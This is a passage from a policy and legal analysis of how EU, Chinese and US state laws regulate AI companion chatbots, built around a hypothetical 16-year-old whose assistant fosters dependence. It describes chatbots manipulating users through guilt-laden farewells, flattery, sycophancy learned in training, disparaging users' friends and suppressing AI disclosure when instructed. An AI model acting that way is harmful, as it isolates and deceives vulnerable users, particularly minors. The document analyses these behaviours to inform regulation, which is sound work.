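The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and only systems intended to change behaviour. Legislators later added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to unintended effects by adding the words "or effect". Under the original wording, an operator could have defended itself by showing that it only wanted people to enjoy its chatbot.

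The informed-decision element makes the manipulation ban harder to apply. Suppose a companion chatbot tells its users every night that it will be sad if they leave. An authority would have to show that this made a 40-year-old user substantially less able to judge whether to go to bed. It would not have to show this for a 12-year-old, and could turn directly to his behaviour and the harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) attribute the difference to children's limited capacity to make such decisions.

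The exploitation ban does not protect people merely because they are lonely. The Commission reasons that loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness may still violate the manipulation ban, but violations of that ban are harder to prove. A lonely 40-year-old therefore has only the manipulation ban to protect him, even if he is more attached to his chatbot than most teenagers are to theirs.

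### Intent and accumulated harm

Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, says the ban on manipulation can apply even if an operator did not intend significant harm. It also mentions harm that accumulates over time. The guidelines expand on both points. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

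The European Commission reads "purposefully manipulative" to include systems that have learned to manipulate without anyone wanting them to, although the phrase seems to require a person with a purpose. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. If people rate flattery highly, the model may learn to flatter, so sycophancy could count as a manipulative technique even if the company never asked for it. Merely incidental manipulation is exempt, provided the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

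For addiction-like behaviour, the Commission considers it enough that the system can undermine people's free choices and that significant harm is reasonably likely to follow at some point, even if none has happened yet. It says psychological harm may build up unnoticed, and tells authorities to consider cumulative effects, the age of those affected, and how long the harm lasts. Short-lived, reversible effects may count for less, unless they occur often. An official can therefore consider eight weeks of conversations as a whole, which the Chinese tests of single answers do not require.

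Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. When manipulation is highly personalized, the Commission also lets them examine its effect on a specific individual. This matters for chatbots with memory, because an average user never sees replies based on what one person has told the chatbot.

### Three companions in the guidelines

The guidelines describe three systems that resemble companion chatbots:

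- A companion app uses human-like features and emotional cues to make its users dependent, and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. The Commission gives this as an example of psychological harm under the manipulation ban.
- A system simulates human emotional responses to children, fosters unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they stay. This is an example of harm under the exploitation ban.
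- A companion app uses a human-like design and emotion-sensing software to keep users more engaged, but is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. This app is legal.

The first and last apps could have the same design and differ only in what happens to their users. To find out which one it has built, a company would need to follow its users for months, and the answer might be different for teenagers than for adults.

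### Dana's case, element by element

Suppose Dana lives in the EU and her parents complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. The authority obtains her conversations and the operator's internal records. It can easily prove that the operator supplied an AI system, but the other elements are harder to prove.

*Exploited vulnerability.* Dana is 16. The Commission regards everyone under 18 as a child and considers children especially prone to form attachments to AI. The operator could reply that its assistant talks to adults the same way and so does not exploit anyone's age. The guidelines give this reply some support, because they apply the manipulation ban when a technique works regardless of a person's vulnerability. Under that ban, the authority would also have to prove impaired decision-making. It could respond by citing the Commission's example of simulated emotion directed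 at children, especially if the operator knew that many of its users were minors.

*Technique.* Recalling the quarrel in week 3 is not manipulative in itself, since a good friend would do the same. The authority has a better case for week 5, when the chatbot tells Dana that it missed her, though it cannot miss anyone, and compares itself favourably with her friends. In week 6, it pressures her by asking "already leaving?" as she tries to go. De Freitas and colleagues found that a similar line, followed by a reproach, kept adults in a chat longer.

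*Objective or effect.* No manager needs to have planned any of this. The operator's own tests are evidence of an effect if they show that the warmer version of its assistant makes sessions longer.

*Distorted behaviour.* Dana's use rose from 20 minutes to 3 hours a day, and she stopped seeing her friends. Under the manipulation ban, the authority would also have to identify a decision that she was less able to make. She gave up her friends through small decisions, such as staying for another half hour or not answering a message, rather than through one large one. Her decisions about her friends would best meet this requirement, because the assistant had given her a reason to think less of her friends.

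*Significant harm.* Dana has no diagnosis and has not hurt herself, and she might be back with her friends in a month. But the Commission recommends caution where children are at risk, and it lists the loss of face-to-face contact as a harm of addictive design. An authority could reasonably find that losing all her friends at 16 is a significant harm.

*Causation* is the hardest element to prove, because the quarrel alone could explain Dana's withdrawal. The European Commission excludes harm from outside causes that the operator could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as depression brought on by events in someone's private life that the system had no information about. Dana told the assistant about the quarrel and it stored what she said, which makes it harder for the operator to argue that her troubles were unforeseeable. But the stored record doesn't prove that the assistant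 made them worse.

The authority might do better to investigate the product. Suppose the operator had randomly given 100,000 teenagers a warm version of the assistant and another 100,000 a plainer one, and that after two months 300 teenagers with the warm version had stopped seeing their friends, compared with 200 with the plainer one. The warm design would then account for about 100 extra cases, or 0.1% of its users. If it never prevented anyone from withdrawing, there would be about a one in three chance that it had caused any given one of the 300 to withdraw, so Dana, as one of them, would probably have withdrawn anyway.

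Whether harm is "reasonably likely" then depends on whether the risk is measured for one user or across all users. A 0.1% risk of isolation is small for one teenager, but a design with that risk would isolate about 1,000 in a million. The Commission's wording favours measuring across users, since the Commission considers it enough that a system can seriously harm "certain users" and that the provider has not taken appropriate precautions. But the Commission gives no minimum percentage, and the trials with adults do not measure the risk for teenagers.

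### Whether the bans miss slow harm

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers significant harm that builds up over time, but doubts that it will prevent the harm done by long conversations with chatbots. His main concern is therapeutic chatbots that mirror their users. A man might tell a chatbot every evening that his work is pointless. If it sympathizes and agrees, he goes to bed a little more convinced each time, and after six months he may be seriously depressed.

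SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a university law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumer organization, object to the threshold of significant harm. They argue that the Commission's contrast between companion apps indirectly permits manipulation until it produces dependence or addiction. They want the Act to recognize emotional manipulation and dependence even without physical harm. In their summary, they overstate the problem by suggesting that the threshold often excludes psychological harm. They concede in their analysis that the Act covers it, as the guidelines expressly confirm, so the disagreement is over how severe the harm must be.

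The reply to both criticisms is that the Act's text already covers accumulated harm and likely effects. An authority can act before the man is ill, and can use everything the chatbot told him over the six months. This is a good answer to the claim that the Act ignores slow harm, but proof remains a problem because it would require evidence from many users over time, and the operator holds most of that evidence.

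The guidelines call for caution where children are concerned, but they also call for authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise finds the threshold high and some elements highly subjective. Lowering the threshold would make cases easier to prove, but it would also expose companies to fines of 7% of turnover for products that many lonely people find comforting. Milder harms are a better fit for rules with smaller penalties.

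### The high-risk class and the Code of Practice

The Act's rules for high-risk systems might seem a better fit. They require a company to manage risks throughout a product's life, keep records and arrange human oversight, so an authority could act without first proving that the product had harmed anyone.

Most companion chatbots are not high-risk under the Act. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring or policing, or if it is part of certain regulated products. The list does not include friendship. It does include emotion recognition, which the Act limits to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The definition may therefore cover a companion chatbot that infers sadness from the user's voice, but not one that infers it from typed words. A chatbot built into a toy or sold as a medical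 device may also be high-risk, depending on the checks that product law requires. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC propose stricter controls on the most immersive companions and an EU review of the classification in light of new evidence.

The Act also regulates the models that chatbots run on. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025.

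Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies must always examine under the Code, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company has to work out how its model could cause such harm, test the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring after release. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

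The Code addresses the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers. It mentions personalized targeting and conversations of many turns, so tests for political persuasion might also detect a model's ability to apply emotional pressure. But Dana's assistant is not part of an influence campaign, and a company could follow the Code carefully without ever checking whether teenagers struggle to end their conversations with a chatbot. The duties also fall on the company that develops the model, so a small firm that builds a companion app on someone else's model usually has none of them.

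### Data protection and the Replika fine

The best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot came under data protection law. In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority announced a €5 million fine against Luka, the American company behind Replika. According to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and did not check ages properly.

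Luka could correct all three faults without changing anything Replika says to its users. The case shows that a regulator can fine a foreign companion-chatbot company without proving that users became dependent on the chatbot, but this regulator examined the company's paperwork and age checks rather than the chatbot's relationship with its users.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personalization more directly, through its rules on consent, fairness and sensitive data, such as information about health or sexual orientation, which people often share with companion chatbots. According to its privacy policy, Replika treats a user's decision to share sensitive information as consent to process it. The clinic and BEUC doubt that a distressed user's consent is free and informed when the product is encouraging them to stay. Replika also treats learning from a user's conversations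 as necessary to fulfil its contract, reasoning that the user signed up for a personalized companion.

Dana's age helps her less under the GDPR than under the AI Act. The GDPR requires a parent's consent only for children under 16, and member states can lower that limit to 13. At 16, she can consent to the processing of her data herself anywhere in the EU. She can ask the operator to delete what it has stored about the quarrel, but she would first have to see that record as a problem.

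### Platform and consumer law

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using dark patterns, which are interface designs that mislead or pressure users. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from their algorithms. However, the Act defines an online platform as a service that distributes its users' material to the public, which a private conversation with an assistant does not do. The Act is therefore more likely to apply to a chatbot inside a social network, such as Snapchat's My AI. Snapchat pins My AI to the top of each user's list of chats and reported 94.7 million monthly EU users in 2025.

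The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may suit week 6 better than any of these laws. It forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise take. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, deciding to continue using a service counts as such a decision. The directive does not require significant harm. If a practice affects an identifiable vulnerable group, such as teenagers, authorities judge it by its likely effect on an average member of that group.

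An authority could therefore argue that "already leaving?" is likely to keep an average 16-year-old in the chat, without having to show that she lost her friends. The farewell experiment is good evidence for this, although its participants were adults. The operator might respond that one line in a conversation is not a commercial practice.

The argument is stronger when a companion chatbot is selling something. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested three chatbots over six weeks, with researchers posing as vulnerable users. Replika began to flirt while still set to act as a friend, and it asked the user to subscribe at moments of high emotional or sexual engagement, which is plainly commercial. The test used one invented person per product, so it documents the practice but not how often real users subscribe in response. The clinic and BEUC also argue that the directive's average consumer,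 who is assumed to be reasonably well informed and rational, is a poor guide to how people behave with products designed to keep them engaged.

Other laws fill smaller gaps. The General Product Safety Regulation covers risks to mental health that fall short of significant harm. People seeking compensation can use national law and, for products sold from 9 December 2026, the revised Product Liability Directive.

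### Two proposals from autumn 2026

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state and add nearly twenty specific duties, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of its ideas, which include rules on dark patterns and addictive design. They leave open whether it would adequately protect consumers dealing with AI agents.

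The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, deals with Dana's situation much more directly. Presenting it, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the main provision, Article 14, which would cover AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Operators would have to avoid features that simulate a relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and by default could not reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it.

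The rule on memory would have prevented the assistant from bringing up the quarrel unasked in week 3. An inspector could check compliance by opening an account as a minor, mentioning a quarrel and coming back the next day, without having to prove that anyone was harmed. But the rule would also stop an assistant from remembering which algebra problems a pupil had got wrong. Without the safety exception, a chatbot could forget a child's suicidal thoughts overnight and miss a serious danger the next day. To use the exception, however, the operator must store conversations and decide which of them matter for safety.

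The rule on dependence is more open to argument. Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that a chatbot can seem like a friend without calling itself one. He also notes that Article 14 does not expressly address training, although training can make a model consistently agreeable. Operators would have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, but small firms would be exempt from the monitoring. Many companion apps come from small firms, so some of the products that most need monitoring could go without it.

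### What applies in December 2026

In 2026, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, changed the AI Act's timetable and added a new ban, but left the bans on manipulation and exploitation unchanged.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and exploitation bans | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
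| Article 50, on telling people that they are dealing with an AI | In force since August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | Added by the Omnibus; in force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Postponed by the Omnibus to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act | Proposals that Parliament and the member states have yet to adopt |

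The new ban is much closer to a content-category rule than the other bans in Article 5 are. On the day it took effect, the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that undress people in photographs. The Commission made these requests under the Digital Services Act, while national authorities and the AI Office are responsible for enforcing the ban itself.

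No authority is publicly known to have enforced Article 5 against a chatbot for manipulating its users or making them dependent, although investigations may be under way in private. The AI Office has been concerned with other dangers. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was hiring 38 more people as enforcement of the model rules began, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organizations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules. Dana's parents could still complain to their national authority, but it would have to judge how much harm is significant, and how likely that harm must be, without an earlier chatbot decision to follow.

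## Disclosures, time reminders and crisis protocols

To enforce a ban on manipulation or induced dependence, an authority has to prove what a chatbot did to someone. New York, California, China and the EU also have rules that can be enforced without this proof. These rules require the operator to interrupt the interaction at set moments, such as the start of a conversation, its third hour, or a mention of suicide, but don't otherwise regulate the relationship between user and chatbot.

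### The duties side by side

| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | China, 2026 Measures, Articles 13 and 18 | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled; always for known minors | Always | Unless it is obvious |
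| Time reminder | Every three hours, repeating that the user is not talking to a human | Every three hours for known minors, suggesting a break and repeating that the chatbot is not human | Every two hours of continuous use, about the time spent | None |
| Response to signs of dependence | None | None | A pop-up or similar alert that the replies come from an AI | None |
| Response to a crisis | Detect it and refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service and prevent suicide and self-harm content | Calm and help the user; in grave cases, contact a guardian or emergency contact | None |
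| Who enforces it | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured people, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Government agencies, with fines of up to 200,000 yuan | National authorities |

The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) only requires the notice to state that the user is not communicating with a human. An earlier Assembly bill would also have required it to state that the companion cannot feel human emotion. The enacted section contains no such wording, although Morrison Foerster attributes similar wording to the law.

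In the EU, the Digital Omnibus did not delay Article 50, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The Commission published non-binding guidelines on 20 July, which become applicable only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* notes that the guidelines limit the exception for obvious cases. This weakens Frei and Sparzynski's earlier objection that well-known chatbots might escape the disclosure duty.

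### Which chatbots count as companions

New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

- keeping information from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction and encourage further use;
- asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt;
- sustaining a dialogue about personal matters.

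An operator could therefore move outside the law's scope by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted emotional questions, no matter how close users felt to it. This change might help some users more than the notice would.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. This definition requires neither memory nor unprompted questions, which makes it slightly broader, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out.

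The exclusions matter more for general-purpose assistants. New York exempts a system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the operator's advertising may affect whether a system is exempt. California exempts a chatbot used *only* for customer service, productivity and similar purposes. An assistant that both summarizes reports and discusses a user's divorce could qualify for New York's exemption but probably not for California's. The Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless expects uncertainty about general-purpose products to continue.

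### Whether it helps to know that a chatbot is an AI

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label modelled on the EU rule, in the week before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and hide this aim. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no label, a prominent AI label, or the same label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions.

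| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference to persuasion or to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. People did notice it, and 97.8% of those shown only the label remembered it afterwards. But 98–99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label told them almost nothing new. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

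Learning the chatbot's aim did halve the persuasion, and it made people rate the chatbot about 5 points colder. A companion app could similarly disclose, for instance, that the operator has instructed the character to keep users talking. But if a chatbot is clingy because training rewarded it for replies that people liked, its instructions may contain nothing to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect could fade with repetition, and they studied short political conversations rather than attachment.

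Some researchers think AI notices could increase attachment. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people confide in chatbots because a machine will not judge them or gossip, and that confiding brings them closer. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the paper. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) lends this some support. It found that people who saw an AI as non-human tended to confide in it more deeply. People also confided more when they felt that the AI followed their way of thinking. This evidence is correlational, however, and people who confide a great deal may have come to see the AI as more like them as a result.

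*CompanionSim* (2026), by contrast, found that in its US sample, a chatbot's statements that it was an AI lowered people's ratings of its likability and their cognitive trust, meaning their confidence in its competence. The contrasting findings could both be right, because someone may like a chatbot less after such a statement and still feel safer telling it a secret than telling a colleague.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminding an isolated person that their companion is not human may make them feel more alone and, in the worst case, could encourage thoughts of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* described a milder reaction to such reminders, saying "It feels really bad to suddenly realize" mid-conversation that one is talking to an AI. But 4 of the 16 participants had wondered whether they could one day share a reality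 with their companion, in this life or the next, or firmly believed they could. A reminder might correct that belief, or it might hurt the people who hold it most strongly.

Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, so that they don't spoil harmless ones. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, however, think these may be the conversations in which a reminder does the most harm, and want research into when to pause them. The American laws base the timing of reminders on the clock, regardless of what the user is discussing.

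A chatbot can also contradict the on-screen notice that it is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested current systems and found that most usually identified themselves as AI, but that they failed to in some common uses and that instructions could easily suppress the disclosure. New York's law requires the operator to display a notice but doesn't expressly require the chatbot to answer truthfully when a user asks whether it is real. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots does require disclosure when a user asks.

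### Whether reminders make people stop

No published trial seems to have tested whether break reminders get people to leave a companion chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from gambling machines, whose operators have used pop-up messages for years. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* found nine studies of generic messages, with mixed results. Several found no benefit, and in one study some messages were associated with more gambling. In another, warnings restrained people who were winning but not people who were losing. If lonely users resemble the losing gamblers, reminders may be least effective for the people who most need them, although this is only an analogy.

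*Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* reports that experiments have found that messages asking players to consider how long they have been playing, and whether they need a break, affect behaviour more than purely informative ones. New York's notice is purely informative, while California's suggestion of a break and China's reminder about time are somewhat closer to the more effective messages.

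The most promising result involved limits that players set themselves. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment in which 59 students set a spending limit before playing a virtual slot machine. About 90% of those who got a reminder at the limit kept to it, compared with 43% of the others. With groups of about 30, the size of the effect is uncertain, and money is easier to measure than emotional reliance. Still, a chatbot could ask users when they want to stop and remind them at that time, though none of these laws requires it.

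Repetition is another problem. A New Yorker who opens a companion app every day will see the same disclosure at least 365 times a year and will probably stop reading it. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown during chatbot conversations, recommends limiting repetitive warnings and letting users adjust how often they appear. All its participants used the chatbot first without warnings and then with them, so the study is better evidence of how people experienced the warnings than of whether the warnings changed their behavior.

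### How a crisis protocol works

According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), chatbot operators in New York must make reasonable efforts to detect a user's expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line. California requires a referral for the same kinds of expressions. Its operators must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must publish the details online.

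In City-Yuwa's translation, China's Article 13 requires an operator that notices extreme mood swings in a user to respond with messages that calm the user and encourage them to seek help. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening state, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss, the operator must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 requires operators to collect these contact details when users register.

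A crisis protocol still works by recognizing a category of content. Software estimates whether a message expresses suicidal thoughts, much as the filter on Dana's conversations looked for violence or sexual material. Unlike that filter, it also examines what the user writes, and a match can lead to help rather than a block. This suits a user who writes that he wants to die, but works less well for one who writes that she wants to join her companion in its world, because she may not mention death at all. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo report that a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

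False alarms also matter. To take invented numbers, suppose that users express suicidal thoughts in 1,000 of a million conversations, and that a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 conversations correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about one alert in 12 would be right. Showing a hotline number to someone who was quoting a song does little harm, but calling a teenager's mother could do a lot, particularly if the teenager had been talking about her. China's rule reduces this risk by reserving the call for clear cases, but the call may then come late.

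Detection also reduces users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that operators may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive information about mental health, which could conflict with their duties under privacy law. California requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but doesn't define them.

Companion apps could do much better at referring users in crisis to help. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared their responses with those of general-purpose language models in simulated crises. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the companion apps' crisis-referral coverage was 5.4%, against 82.9% for the general models. The general models' figure rose to 96.7% once the user was planning suicide. The companion apps did listen without judging, on average nearly seven times per trial, but listening alone doesn't tell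 users where to get help. A low rate doesn't prove that an app broke New York's law, which requires reasonable efforts rather than success, but it does show that a duty to refer could change how these products behave.

### Reports and lawsuits

New York requires no reports, but from 1 July 2027 California operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. If an operator's referrals doubled, readers could not tell whether its users were in more distress or its detector was catching more real cases or raising more false alarms.

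The report may contain only the listed information, which does not include how long people use the chatbots or whether they struggle to stop. An earlier draft of SB 243 required outside audits, which might have examined such things, but legislators removed that requirement.

Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, and the penalties go to a suicide prevention fund. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If an operator failed to show a known minor the break reminder on 30 evenings, and a court counted each evening as a separate violation, the damages would be at least $30,000. But the minor would first have to prove that the missing reminders injured her, which would be difficult because there is little evidence that reminders work.

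A missing crisis referral supports a stronger claim because its link to the injury is easier to argue. The California Assembly has since passed SB 1119, a children's safety bill drafted to amend the section that contains these duties.

### The case for interruptions

Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, has answered the objection that users already know they are talking to a machine. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), he says people know it is an AI but "start to treat it like it is a human", and that reminders interrupt the process by which some of them become attached. His account is more plausible than the idea that users are deceived. The label experiment doesn't refute it, because it tested a label during one short chat, not an interruption in the third hour of a nightly conversation.

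The duties are also clear, and any company that can run a chatbot can afford a timer and a line of text. An inspector can check for both by opening an account and chatting for three hours. Neither the company nor the inspector has to decide whether a user's attachment is unhealthy. Adults keep their companions under these duties, whereas some of Doubao's users lost theirs in July 2026. Because the burdens are so small, even a small benefit could justify a reminder, provided that it doesn't distress many people.

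The case for the crisis duties is the strongest. A referral may reach someone at 3 am who has told nobody else, and the companion apps' poor results suggest that many operators would not provide one unless required to.

Adults in New York and China can close the reminders and keep talking, although official descriptions suggest stronger limits. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement, reposted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists a duty to "interrupt extended use". Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reported that the Chinese rules require platforms to "limit excessive use", but the rules require operators to offer time limits only in minor mode.

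### Dana's eight weeks with interruptions

Suppose that Dana's assistant counts as a companion under the New York, California and Chinese rules, that the operator knows she is 16, and that she does all her chatting each day in one sitting.

| Week | New York | California | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 20 minutes | Daily notice | AI notice | AI notice | AI notice, unless obvious |
| 3: 40 minutes | Daily notice | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
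| 5: 90 minutes | Daily notice | Nothing new | Perhaps a dependence alert | Nothing new |
| 6: 2 hours | Daily notice | Nothing new | Perhaps a dependence alert; the time reminder falls due as she leaves | Nothing new |
| 8: 3 hours | Daily notice; three-hour notice as she leaves | Break reminder as she leaves | Perhaps a dependence alert; time reminder after two hours | Nothing new |

Dana first gets the American time reminders in week 8, after she has stopped seeing her friends, and they appear just as she is about to end the conversation anyway. If she talked for 90 minutes after school and 90 minutes before bed, she might not get them at all, because the laws apply to "continuing" interactions without defining how long a break ends an interaction. Someone who talked to a chatbot for two hours and 55 minutes every day for eight weeks would spend about 163 hours with it and never get a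 reminder.

Even this table overstates the protection Dana would get. In New York, the operator would argue that the assistant is exempt because it designs and markets it mainly for research and efficiency. The assistant's unprompted mention of the quarrel in week 3 weakens that argument, especially if it asked how Dana felt about it. California's definition fits her assistant better. But if the operator didn't know her age, she would get no break reminder, and probably no AI notice either, since few people would mistake a well-known assistant for a person.

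China's dependence alert is the only interruption that the change in Dana's behaviour could trigger before week 6. The Measures don't define the signs of excessive dependence, so one operator might send the alert when her use passes an hour and another might never send it. An alert in week 5 would remind her that an AI had written the replies, which she has known since week 1.

Dana's conversations would not trigger any crisis protocol, because she never mentions suicide or self-harm and shows no extreme mood swings. If she wrote in week 9 that she no longer wanted to live, the New York, California and Chinese rules would all require a response, and that response could save her life.

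Until then, the assistant could keep using the quarrel to flatter Dana and comparing itself with her friends without breaching any of these duties. In China, a pop-up advising her to watch the time might appear in week 6 just as the assistant asked, "already leaving?"

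## Banned relationship features and duties to assess risk: the newer US state laws

Once a teenager has dismissed a notice or a break reminder, her chatbot can go back to flattering her and telling her that it missed her. Two state laws signed in 2026 address that behaviour directly. New York's Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, forbids operators to offer minors twelve kinds of design feature, whether or not anyone comes to harm. California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 10 September, requires operators to assess foreseeable harms to children before they release a chatbot, and to reduce those harms. Large operators must also pay for outside audits.

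LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, considers these the most comprehensive chatbot laws so far. Gluck contrasts New York's broad prohibitions with California's system of assessments, audits and parental controls. But California's SB 1119 also lists forbidden behaviours, and its list overlaps with New York's.

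### New York's twelve features

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) gives the text that the legislature passed. An "unsafe AI companion feature" is a design feature that does any of the following:

| Item | What the chatbot does | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| a | Suggests that it is a human being or character, is alive or has human emotions | Relationship |
| b | States or implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority | Relationship |
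| c | Offers personal opinions or makes emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them | Relationship |
| d | Flatters the user or behaves sycophantically | Relationship |
| e | Asks about or comments on the user's emotions, beyond a direct response to a prompt | Relationship |
| f | Uses health information or personal matters that it learned from the user more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session | Relationship |
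| g | Deceives minors about being a machine without feelings | Relationship |
| h | Simulates companionship or deceives minors in another way that the attorney general identifies by regulation | Relationship |
| i | Promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Content |
| j | Encourages secrecy, self-isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults | Both |
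| k | Puts user engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | Relationship |
| l | Produces or facilitates sexually explicit material | Content |

Only the items on self-harm and sexual material are typical of older lists of forbidden content. Most of the others concern how the chatbot presents itself and how it uses what it knows about the user. But nine of the twelve items still describe outputs, so an inspector can often find a violation by reading a single reply. For example, "I missed you today" suggests a human emotion whether or not the user is isolated.

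This makes Article 48 much easier to enforce than China's ban on inducing dependence or the EU's ban on manipulation, because nobody has to show what the sentence did to the user. But the law also forbids the sentence in the many conversations where it does no harm.

Sycophancy is harder to detect from one reply, because agreeing with a user is only a problem if the chatbot would have agreed with almost anything. Lawmakers have good reason to regulate it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, and a single sycophantic exchange left participants less willing to repair a conflict. But Article 48 does not define sycophancy, so an operator cannot tell how much agreement is too much.

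The engagement item is even harder to prove. To show that a chatbot put engagement ahead of its guardrails, the attorney general would need to know what the guardrails were and how the operator had trained or instructed the model. That evidence is in the company's records rather than in the conversation.

### One reply "at any point"

A feature is unsafe if it produces one of these results "at any point" during an interaction, so an operator can't defend itself by pointing out that the chatbot behaved well for the first two hours. This wording suits chatbots that become warmer during a conversation, a change that a ten-message test would miss.

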